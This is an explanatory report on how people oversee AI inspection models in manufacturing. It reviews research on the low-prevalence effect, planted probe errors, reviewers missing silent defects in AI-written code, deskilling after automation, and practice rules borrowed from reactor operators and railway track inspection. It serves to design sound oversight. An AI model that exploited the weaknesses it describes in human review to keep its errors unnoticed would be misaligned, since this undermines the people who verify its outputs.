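Suppose an inspector rejects 89% of cracked parts and 11% of sound ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.5 and a criterion of zero. After a month in which cracks are rare, the same inspector rejects 71% of cracked parts and under 3% of sound ones. The sensitivity is still 2.5, but the criterion has risen to 0.7. The inspector can tell cracked parts from sound ones as well as before, but now misses 29% of the cracked parts instead of 11%.

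Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1–30% of trials to one with targets in about half. The average shift in criterion was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The shift increased with the gap in prevalence. It did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners, so training alone is unlikely to remove it.

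The size of the shift is less certain than its existence. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large studies did, which suggests that some weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the shift in criterion larger by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Many factory reviewers never hear whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues think that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in such workplaces. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time without feedback, the criterion has even moved the other way, and people began to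 count doubtful examples as clear ones became rare. An inspector who has not seen a real crack for weeks might likewise start to reject parts for harmless scratches.

The low-prevalence effect does more harm when people approve every output than when they review a sample. An approver who misses 30% of cracked parts lets that 30% leave the plant. A sample review can detect a fault by finding just one of the errors it produces. In the earlier example, with 1% bad parts and a sample of 373, a reviewer who misses 30% of errors still has a 93% chance of finding at least one, only slightly below the 95% for a reviewer who misses 20%. But reviewers of a good model may see no errors for six months before a fault begins. Experiments that mix a few targets into an hour of trials don't reproduce that, and the reviewers' criterion could shift much further than it does in those experiments.

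### Making errors seem less rare

A plant cannot add real defects to keep its reviewers alert, but it can try to change what they expect. Kunar and colleagues tested several ways to do this on university participants with no medical training. In their first experiment, 60 people searched 500 mammograms for tumours that the researchers had inserted into 4% of the images. After each block of images, two of the three groups received a false score. People told that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice the usual share, then missed fewer, but they also raised more false alarms and became no better at telling images with tumours from those without. Telling people that they were doing better than average had no effect. In a second experiment, people received false feedback about both misses and false alarms. Their misses stayed the same and their false alarms rose.

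A factory that lied to its reviewers in this way would soon lose their trust, so gentler methods are more interesting. Kunar and colleagues had people sign a pledge to do their best, which helped in a search for letters but not with mammograms. Explaining the medical importance of the task reduced misses in the mammogram search. A plant could similarly show reviewers what a cracked brake part does in service, though the experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

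A more promising method is to put known errors among the real items. Psychologists call these probe trials or catch trials. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage, mainly to train and monitor the screeners. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes also help people find the real targets. In four experiments, Michigan State University students searched screens of scattered letters.

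In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among similar-looking Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real trials had a T, and the students received no feedback on them. In one condition, the researchers mixed in 50 probes, which were extra trials that always contained a T, and showed where the T was with a red circle after each one. The students found more of the real Ts than without probes, and false alarms stayed very rare. A single block of 50 extra trials, half of them with a T, worked about as well as spreading probes throughout the session.

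The second experiment exposed the method's main weakness, which was that probes did not help people find a target that never appeared in them. Its 160 participants looked for two targets, a T and an O, while Becker and colleagues varied how often each appeared in the probes. The more often a target appeared there, the more the probes helped people find it in the real trials. Eye tracking in the third experiment may explain why. Participants looked first at shapes that resembled the frequent probes, but they did not examine more shapes in total.

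This means that a reviewer who regularly sees planted surface cracks will probably get better at finding surface cracks but not contaminated welds. Checking the model with the test tray of known bad parts has the same limit. A plant that uses probes should vary them widely and add every new type of defect that turns up, but it should not expect them to help with a type nobody has seen.

In their fourth experiment, with 81 students, Becker and colleagues tested whether probes helped because of the feedback or merely because they were present. Participants found 68.7% of the real targets in blocks without probes and 74.4% in blocks with them. For the target that appeared in most of the probes, the rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Probes helped even without feedback, which suggests that they work mostly by making targets seem more common. Results were still better overall with feedback, and Becker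 and colleagues recommend it. This doesn't contradict the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, because feedback on probes always shows people a target that was there, while feedback on every trial mostly shows them that there was none.

An improvement of six points is modest, and it required reviewers to check fake items, which made up one item in six in the first experiment and one in four in the later ones. A plant could spend the same effort on something else, such as a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) makes roughly this comparison for a screening service in the Australian state of Victoria, where two radiologists read every mammogram and a third decides if they disagree. In the paper's alternative, only one person reads each image, and the time saved is spent reading extra images that always contain a target. These fakes made up about two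 images in five and raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%.

Their participants, mostly students, looked for letters in one experiment and simulated tumours in the other. In both, the catch trials probably led to more hits and more false alarms than double reading did. With the simulated tumours, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, with no sign of better sensitivity. Chen and Howe had planned a clinical trial if the method worked, but concluded that they could not recommend one.

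The two studies can be reconciled. Becker and colleagues compared probes with no probes, whereas Chen and Howe compared probes with another person's reading. The targets also differed. A T is easy to recognise once someone looks at it, so people who search more eagerly find more Ts and make few mistakes. A fuzzy tumour resembles its background, so people who are readier to report one will report many that aren't there. Probes are therefore more likely to help with missing components than with porosity in castings.

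How much false alarms matter depends on what the plant does with the flagged parts. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a reviewer who examines 373 accepted parts would send about 75 of them to the laboratory. That may be acceptable once a month for brake parts but excessive for door handles. Double reading also has problems. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which the second person tended to miss the same targets as the first, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on double reading as inconclusive.

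### Overseeing AI that acts or gives advice

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, studied control room work, where operators watch a continuous process instead of judging items one at a time as inspectors do. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant and were split into four groups of 23. The first group had a basic alarm system, the second had one that filtered out less important alarms, and the third also had its procedures on screen. The fourth had all of this and an AI system that named the probable cause of a fault and recommended what to do. Each participant handled three faults. In the hardest, they had to spend 18 minutes keeping a reactor from overheating while many alarms went off.

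Filtering the alarms clearly helped with that fault. The second group made fewer serious errors than the first, although its members took longer to respond and set the cooling less precisely. The filter made little difference with the two simpler faults.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compares 47 people who used the simulator with or without the AI system. Those with AI support reacted faster, faced fewer alarms and felt less burdened. But the plant ended up in about the same condition in both groups, and the group without AI scored better on overall performance. Situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening in the process, was lower with AI support, although Abbas and colleagues write in their summary that it increased. Eye tracking showed that people with the AI system looked more at its suggestions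 and less at the written procedure.

Abbas and colleagues did not test whether operators would notice bad advice, though that pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on operators to do so. The researchers treated the AI system's recommendations as ideal and measured human error partly by how far people departed from them, so an operator who sensibly rejected a wrong recommendation would have been scored as mistaken.

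Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026) ran an experiment with planted errors in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent that wrote short programs. Each person received six programs, of which two were correct, two had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and two had a silent defect, which the check did not reveal. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions. Before handing the work over, they could read the code, run it with their own examples or question the agent.

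Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the compulsory test in 65 of the 71 cases, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. Dissanayake and colleagues found that in 23 cases, people only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases, they tested a risk that was relevant to the task, and 35 of these tests produced evidence of the defect. Five people looked at that evidence but didn't understand it, and four saw the problem but failed to fix it.

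One program, for example, was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but ignored the refunds. Tests with ordinary charges didn't reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund did, because the balance should have been zero. Reviewers of industrial AI can also miss an error by testing only cases where it doesn't appear, such as when a camera overlooks cracks near the edge of a part and they test it only on parts cracked in the middle.

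People were also poor judges of their own success. In 79% of the cases where they left a silent defect in place, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A reviewer's signed statement of confidence is therefore almost no evidence that the result is correct. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on programs whose defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on the others. That doesn't prove that slowing reviewers down would help, because finding and fixing a defect takes time.

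Knowledge of the work seems to have mattered more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If the same holds in factories, a metallurgist who has never used the model would review its assessments of castings better than an experienced user who knows little about metal.

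Dissanayake and colleagues also found that alertness can fade quickly. People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the drop may be partly chance. Results improved from 28% in the first half of the session to 51% in the second, after participants had seen which of their first three programs were wrong. Practice may explain some of this, and one participant admitted to suspecting a trap. Still, the improvement suggests that reviewers may benefit from seeing their misses. Showing these at the end of a batch avoids the stream of "correct" messages that makes rare errors harder to find.

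*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection station in a Turkish factory where a robot arm with a camera scans cooker hoods for surface defects. The AI system marks suspicious areas on a screen and sounds an alert, and an operator checks each marked area. Inspection time per hood fell from 82 to 61 seconds, and the station needed one operator instead of three. Operators reported much less mental effort and looked at the hood itself 82% less often.

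Ünal and colleagues say this relieves tired eyes, and it probably does, but it also gives operators fewer chances to notice a scratch that the system has not marked. Their defect detector was about 85% accurate, and most of its errors were false alarms, which the operator can correct. The researchers did not plant errors or count the defects that operators missed, so the 82% can't be converted into a detection rate. It still suggests that the operator of such a cell should not count as a backup check for missed defects unless somebody has measured how many the operator finds. Several operators said in interviews that they felt less directly engaged when the robots took over part of the task.

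### Why realistic experiments are hard to run

The Siemens test is the only one of these experiments in which factory workers judged real products and the researchers knew which verdicts were wrong. Its model erred on about 2.5% of the boards. If the model had erred on only 0.01% of them, each worker would have had to judge 50,000 photographs to see five errors. At five seconds each, that would take about 70 hours per person, and Siemens would have had to spare the whole shift for nearly two weeks. This is probably why experimenters keep using student volunteers, sessions of an hour or so, and error rates far above those of a good production line.

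Such experiments are still good for comparing methods. Workers at Siemens were randomly assigned to see the heatmaps or not, so the difference between the groups very likely came from the heatmaps, and a plant with similar boards and displays can reasonably expect a benefit. The detection rates don't transfer as well. In the programming study, the same participants using the same agent resolved between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. Detection rates for two inspection jobs in one factory could easily differ as much.

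A plant therefore has to measure its own reviewers, which is also harder when errors are rare. If it tests them with a batch in which 14% of the parts are bad, they will expect defects and probably perform better than they do in routine work. Hiding a few known errors in the normal samples gives a more accurate figure, but it takes months to get a useful one.

None of these experiments varied the time between reviews. Participants worked for an hour or two at most, so the results don't show whether people who spend months checking an AI system's verdicts can still inspect a part without it.

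## Whether reviewers keep the skill to check unaided

Inspectors learn to recognise a bad part by examining many parts and finding out which ones were bad. When an AI model takes over the inspection, the people who review its outputs lose most of that experience, and their ability to judge a part without the model may fade. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described this problem in process plants where computers had taken over routine control.

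### Bainbridge's argument

Automation leaves operators to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both jobs depend on skills that the old routine work maintained. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so someone who has spent years watching an automated process may have become a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong with the process, which demands more skill than usual.

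People also recall best the knowledge they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, a plant that tests its reviewers soon after installing a model could overestimate how well later reviewers will check parts unaided. Its first reviewers will probably be former inspectors, but their successors may never have inspected parts for a living.

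Bainbridge also doubted that people could monitor well. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Requiring them to keep a log does not solve the problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that is impossible. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, since they get the least practice. She also warned against making the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Plants that use seeded errors can reduce this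 risk by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were deliberate.

### The colonoscopy study and its critics

Bainbridge doesn't establish how fast skill fades. The closest measurements come from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Their usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Unlike the share of defects an inspector catches, this rate also falls when fewer patients have adenomas.

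Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp-detection system in late 2021. From then on, the system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the introduction, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after it. The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

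The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may therefore have seen different patients and had less time for each. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the inspections took. They point out that the later group included more men, which should have raised the rate, though it was also slightly younger.

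The results with AI switched on are also hard to interpret, because doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without AI before its introduction. Either they had lost more skill than the AI could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists time trends, a different mix of patients and the season as possible explanations for the decline. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone caused it. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling in medicine.

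In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but call it skill reallocation. Doctors who rely on the AI to spot polyps may pay more attention to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

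Later studies did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They measured the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before the AI and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and was 36.3% afterwards. The difference between the periods before and after AI use was not significant for either group.

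Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Reviewers in a plant are like the Polish doctors, since they work with the model all the time. The Norwegian result also doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss.

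Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline either. They analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination units. Here too, doctors may simply have improved over time. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences between patients can affect a study of this kind and advise caution.

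A plant cannot use these studies to estimate how fast its reviewers will lose skill. But the studies are a reason to test reviewers without the model, because a loss of skill may not show in results obtained with the model switched on.

### Recent practice among pilots

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) summarises the evidence from aviation, where simulators make skill easier to measure. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found a link between airline pilots' recent flying experience and how well they flew manually. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual precision approach. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

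These studies compared pilots who already differed in how much they flew, so other differences between them could explain part of the link. They still suggest that long experience is a poor substitute for recent practice. Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who rely on automation keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills needed to fly manually. This is discouraging for inspection, which depends mostly on cognitive skills such as recognition and judgement.

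### Why a better checker can leave people less prepared

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation in which people look for errors with the help of an automated checker. In a factory, the checker would be the AI inspection model. They measure skill by squaring sensitivity, the ability to tell bad items from good ones, because independent sources of evidence then simply add up:

total sensitivity² = baseline + human skill + checker's contribution

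The baseline is what people can do without training for the task. If reviewers raise false alarms on 5% of good items, the share of errors they detect is:

detection = Φ(total sensitivity − 1.645)

Here Φ converts a position on the normal curve into a percentage. A baseline of 0.25, human skill of 5.12 and a checker contribution of 2.25 add up to 7.62. Total sensitivity is the square root of that sum, 2.76, at which people detect 86.8% of errors. If the checker fails, its contribution drops to zero and detection falls to 75.0%.

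The model then follows skill over time. In the illustration, 15% of it fades in each period, and practice and training add to what is left:

next period's skill = 0.85 × current skill + new skill from practice and training

Skill gained in one period can be used only from the next, so training that starts when the checker fails comes too late to help with that day's errors. Practice also costs money, because people do by hand some work that automation would do faster.

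The organisation compares this cost with the harm from missed errors. Suppose its people have a skill of 2.46. One more unit of skill would raise detection by about seven percentage points with the weakest checker in the illustration, but by only about 0.1 points with the strongest, because that checker leaves few errors to find. The same unit would add 11 points if the checker failed, but a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period. The organisation therefore spends less on practice and training when its checker is better, even though it foresees the loss of skill.

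The table shows three such organisations after the checker has worked for a long time. They differ only in how good their checker is.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while the checker works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

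These are outputs of the model, not measurements. Gan and Gan chose the rate of skill loss, the costs and the frequency of failures for illustration.

The organisation with the best checker has acted correctly by its own standard. In the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, while the organisation with the weakest checker misses 15.0%. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. A plant that needs a minimum detection rate even when its model fails must therefore set that minimum as a separate requirement. In the illustration, a minimum of 50% adds about 15% to costs with the best checker and nothing with the other two.

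The result depends on people adding evidence that the checker lacks. If glare on a part misleads both the reviewer and the model, their contributions can't simply be added together. Gan and Gan also assume that the organisation notices the failure at once and starts to rebuild its skills. If the failure is silent, the organisation has no reason to start rebuilding until somebody finds the fault.

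Reviewers who judge parts without seeing the model's verdict are the most likely to find a fault in the model, so their unaided skill matters before anyone knows of a failure. In the earlier example, the model wrongly passes 1% of parts and reviewers examine 373 accepted parts a week. If they catch 75.0% of the bad parts they examine, each review has a 94% chance of finding the fault, and the mean delay in finding it is about four days. If they catch 21.5%, the chance falls to 55% and the mean delay rises to about nine days.

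### How much skill to hold in reserve

Once a plant knows that its model has failed, it may have to rely on its existing reviewers while it trains more. Suppose skill fades by 10% a month and new training takes four months to help. The existing reviewers' skill then has to last through three monthly losses, so they must start with 1/0.9³, or 1.37 times, the minimum skill. With the same baseline and false-alarm rate as before, reviewers who must always detect at least 75% of errors have to start by detecting about 85%.

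The reserve can be smaller if trainees are already close to qualifying, or if manual inspection during the failure restores skill quickly. Reviewers can also accept more false alarms for a while. In the illustration, raising the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% increases detection in the least prepared organisation from 21.5% to 50.6%. On a parts line, this would mean setting aside one good part in five, which may be tolerable for a few days.

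A plant may not need reviewers who can check parts unaided if it can stop the line, hold shipments or rely on a second kind of sensor. Otherwise, it needs enough of these reviewers to cover the work. At ten seconds per part, inspecting 10,000 parts a day takes about 28 hours, so one excellent reviewer could not replace the model.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

Some industries already require recent practice by law. The US rules in eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* require licensed operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to keep their active status, which is roughly a ninth of full-time work. Operators who fall short must complete at least 40 hours of shift duties under the direction of a qualified operator before they resume. These hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift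 handovers, which also bring the operator up to date with the plant.

Ordinary shifts give operators little practice in emergencies, so the rules also require a training programme that repeats at least every two years. Operators practise some events annually, such as a loss of coolant or electrical power, and others every two years, such as the failure of a nuclear instrument. They can use a suitable simulator for events they do not practise at the plant. They must also pass an annual operating test and a written examination, and the plant keeps their answers and results. If an evaluation clearly shows the need, they go through an accelerated programme.

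These requirements may change, because the operator licensing rules are among those the NRC is revising (NRC, 2026). The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, gives expected dates of 14 September for the proposed rule and 31 March 2027 for the final rule.

Gan and Gan report that US airline pilots must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the preceding 90 days. This count does not show how much a pilot flew by hand between takeoff and landing. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to include more manual flight in operations and training. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency was poorly equipped to determine how often pilots flew manually. A plant that records only hours spent on AI review would likewise not know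 how much its reviewers practice checking unaided, because a reviewer could spend all those hours agreeing with the model.

### What a rule for AI reviewers would specify

Gan and Gan suggest adapting three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the plant needs rather than on a number of hours. The plant must therefore first name the defects that matter and set a detection rate and a tolerable false-alarm rate for each.

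The practice requirement should count the defects each reviewer judges, because someone can inspect thousands of good parts without practising recognising a bad one. On the parts line, 2% of parts are defective and the model normally rejects nearly all of them, so a sample of accepted parts contains almost no defects. The plant can solve this by sampling from all the parts the line produces, including the rejects. A random sample of 381 parts would contain about 373 accepted parts and eight rejected ones. The plant would have to remove any reject marks and hide the model's verdicts until reviewers had recorded their own.

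The weekly review would then find the model's errors about as well as before, and would give reviewers about 100 defects a quarter to practise on. At ten seconds per part, the review would take little more than an hour a week. However, the model can already detect most of these defects, so the plant should add rarer types as seeded errors.

A little experimental evidence supports having reviewers judge first. In *Borrowed or kept?*, people who had to commit to their own position before consulting AI later reasoned no worse without it than people who had never used it. Those who adopted the AI's output directly did worse. The experiment tested people 20 minutes after a single writing session, so it is only weak evidence about reviewers who inspect outputs for months.

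The unaided test should use new parts whose condition the plant has verified by other means. Because reviewers expect defects in a test, it should measure how well they tell bad parts from good ones (their sensitivity), not just the share of defects they catch. Even with 100 bad and 100 good parts, the estimate is rough. A reviewer who appears to catch 75% of defects at a 5% false-alarm rate could be catching between 57% and 88%. Using 400 good parts instead of 100 would reduce the uncertainty in sensitivity by about a third. Testing the same reviewers with the model switched on would show what the model adds.

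How often to test depends on how quickly skill fades. If reviewers start with 1.37 times the skill they need and lose 10% a month, they will fall to the minimum in three months. The plant has to detect and correct the decline within that time, so if refresher training takes a month to work, tests can be at most two months apart. Nobody has measured the real rate for factory inspectors, so a plant could begin with quarterly tests and adjust the interval once it has its own results.

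The right-hand column of the table gives an example for a plant with four reviewers. Its numbers are starting points that the plant would adjust to its own test results.

| Requirement | Reactor operators | Reviewers on the parts line |
|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Each reviewer judges about 25 defective parts a quarter, mixed with good ones, before seeing the model's verdict |
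| Rare events | Practice of listed events every one or two years | Each listed type of defect at least once a year, planted if necessary |
| Test | Operating test every year and a written examination in each training programme | Unaided test every quarter at first |
| After a lapse | 40 hours under direction, with a plant tour and shift handovers | One weekly sample judged independently alongside a qualified reviewer, and a briefing on changes to products and the model |
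| Records | Tests, answers and any extra training | Verdicts before and after seeing the model's output, test results and training |

The plant manager would have to free up time for the test and take reviewers who fail it off the rota. The test records would also help the plant show that its reviewers have the competence Article 26 of the AI Act requires of overseers. If too few reviewers pass to inspect production by hand, the plant should plan to stop the line or hold shipments when the model fails.

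## A tested change of interval: track inspection on US railways

A plant considering less frequent reviews of its AI system has hardly any public evidence of what happens when people check less. The closest case comes from American railways. In December 2025, the rail safety regulator allowed them to halve human track inspections if automated systems also measured the track every month, and required them to report what both methods found.

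The case is only an analogy for AI review, because the automated systems need not use machine learning. They measure track geometry, the position and shape of the rails. Sensors on a rail vehicle record the gauge (the distance between the rails), how level the two rails are with each other, and how straight and even each one is. Software then compares the readings with the limits for that line. Such a system can break down or lose its calibration, but it is easier to review than most AI systems because a person can check its readings with a measuring tool.

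Federal rules normally require a qualified person to inspect main track visually twice a week, or once a week on slower lines with little freight and no passenger trains. The inspector walks or drives along the rails.

### Seven years of trials

The Long Island Rail Road has inspected its track once a week since the 1970s, under a waiver that also requires it to run a staffed geometry car every quarter. The freight railways wanted to do something similar with unstaffed systems. In 2018, the Federal Railroad Administration approved test programmes for the Class I railways, the largest in the country (Federal Railroad Administration, 2025). Each programme combined automated runs and visual inspections slightly differently.

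In January 2021, the regulator gave one of these railways, BNSF, a waiver to extend its test to more routes. It refused a similar request from Norfolk Southern in 2022 and ended the remaining programmes. In FreightWaves' *FRA slows Class I railroad implementation of improved track and train inspections*, the railways' trade association accuses the regulator of impeding progress on safety and calls the 1971 inspection rules outdated.

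Meanwhile, a working group of the regulator's safety advisory committee met 11 times to seek a consensus. It saw the regulator's analysis of the tests in October 2023 and concluded that it could not reach one. The committee's task closed in March 2024 without a recommendation.

The tests could hardly have settled the matter, because several railways never reduced their visual inspections below the legal minimum. Their results could show the benefit of frequent measurement, but not the effect of omitting human inspections. The regulator concluded only that the automated systems had "potential safety benefits". In October 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration's *Rail Integrity and Track Safety Standards* (2024) addressed the less disputed half of the question by proposing to make automated geometry runs compulsory at set frequencies.

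### What the railways asked for and what they got

In April 2025, the Association of American Railroads, a trade association, requested a waiver in *TGMS Waiver Petition* (Gordon, 2025). The regulator received 34 public comments and granted a stricter version of the waiver on 5 December.

| | Railways' request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Automated geometry runs | At least one a month | At least one a month |
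| Limit on geometry defects | 4.0 per 100 miles tested | 2.0 per 100 miles tested |
| Limit on serious geometry defects | 0.2 per 100 miles tested | 0.1 per 100 miles tested |
| Return to two inspections a week | After two consecutive months over a limit | From the next inspection week |
| Time to act on a defect | 72 hours after the run, or 48 if serious | 24 hours after validation, or at once if serious |
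| Records | Railway keeps them for a year | Railway reports monthly and the regulator publishes |

If inspections are evenly spaced and find every defect, a new defect goes undetected for half an interval on average. That is 1.75 days with two inspections a week, 3.5 days with one, and about 7.6 days with two a month. The railways wanted to move from two inspections a week to two a month, which would have more than quadrupled the average delay. The regulator allowed them to move to one a week, which doubled it.

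The regulator chose one inspection a week because this was the most common frequency in the test programmes, and it wanted to see this schedule work widely before considering a further reduction. After the first year it will evaluate the results and decide whether fewer inspections would be appropriate. American nuclear plants also lengthen test intervals one step at a time, but they first calculate the added risk, which the railway decision does not do. The U.S. Department of Transportation presented the waiver as a continuation of the earlier tests, with more data collection so that the regulator could judge the benefits and drawbacks. The Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure's *Automated track inspection goes national*, which favours the technology, similarly interprets the conditions as a sign that the evidence justified a broader test but that the regulator still needed more data.

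### How the conditions work

After an automated system measures a line, a trained railway employee has to review and validate all the data. Every reading over the limit counts as a defect unless the employee decides from the data that it is an error. For example, the measured gauge may jump at a frog, the piece of track where one rail crosses another, even though nothing is wrong there.

The railway must then protect the track, for instance by slowing trains. The deadline is immediate for a serious defect and 24 hours for any other. Someone must also measure every defect on the ground, and the railway reports that measurement to the regulator alongside the system's. Few AI users compare outputs with physical evidence so thoroughly, though the comparison covers only the places where the system reported a defect.

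The 24-hour period starts when the data are validated, whereas the 72 hours the railways proposed would have started at the measurement. A railway that took three days to validate its data could therefore act later than the railways' proposal would have allowed. The regulator requires prompt validation but does not specify a number of hours.

By Saturday, the railway calculates two defect rates. US track is divided into classes with different speed limits, and a geometry defect is a condition that would put the track in a lower class until it is repaired. A serious defect lowers the track by two or more classes. If either rate is over its limit, inspectors go back to two visits a week when the next inspection week starts on Sunday, until both rates are within their limits again.

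The railways had asked for a grace period at this point. Gordon argued that a railway might repair the track after the month's measurement, so the improvement would not appear in that month's figures. A second month would give it time to "cure" the problem without losing the benefits of the waiver. The regulator refused because a rate over the limit already indicates poor maintenance, and waiting two months would not adequately counter the risk of a derailment. Under the railways' proposal, a line with too many defects could have gone two months with four visual inspections instead of the about 17 required by the ordinary rule.

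Gordon was right that a monthly measurement lags behind repairs, but the two possible errors have very unequal consequences. If the railway has already fixed the track, the strict rule leads to a few unnecessary inspections, which the railway can presumably end early by measuring the line again. If it hasn't, trains keep running on bad track that is rarely inspected during the grace period. By the same reasoning, a plant that has reduced how often it reviews its AI system can restore the old frequency after a bad result, before it knows the cause.

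A railway regains its relief as soon as its rates are back within the limits, so a line close to a limit could move in and out of relief every month. ISO 2859-1, the sampling standard described earlier, is stricter, since inspectors must accept five lots in a row before a supplier leaves tightened inspection.

The decision also bans railways from slowing a whole line just before a measurement and lifting the restriction afterwards without doing any work. A slow order lowers the speed limit, and therefore the class the track has to meet, so a railway could cheat by using one to reduce the number of readings that count as defects. Railways may still slow trains as a precaution, which the regulator encourages, but they must repair the track before lifting the order and be able to show records of the work.

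### A limit that a blind system would pass

The two limits have a weakness that would be worse in an AI system. They count only defects that the automated system found and that a reviewer working for the railway did not dismiss. The recorded defect rate would fall if a sensor stopped detecting wide gauge or if the reviewer dismissed too many readings as errors, and the lower rate would help the railway keep its reduced inspections.

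As a safeguard, the railway's monthly reports must include evidence that the system was working during each run. The regulator may also send its own measuring vehicles over the same track and compare the results, and it may suspend the waiver if its inspectors' reports differ significantly from the railway's. These checks are useful, but the regulator doesn't have to make them at set intervals. The monthly reports also list the defects that human inspectors find, but no number of defects triggers a return to two inspections a week. A plant that copies the return rule should base it on something the model can't influence, such as the number of bad parts that reviewers find among those the model accepted.

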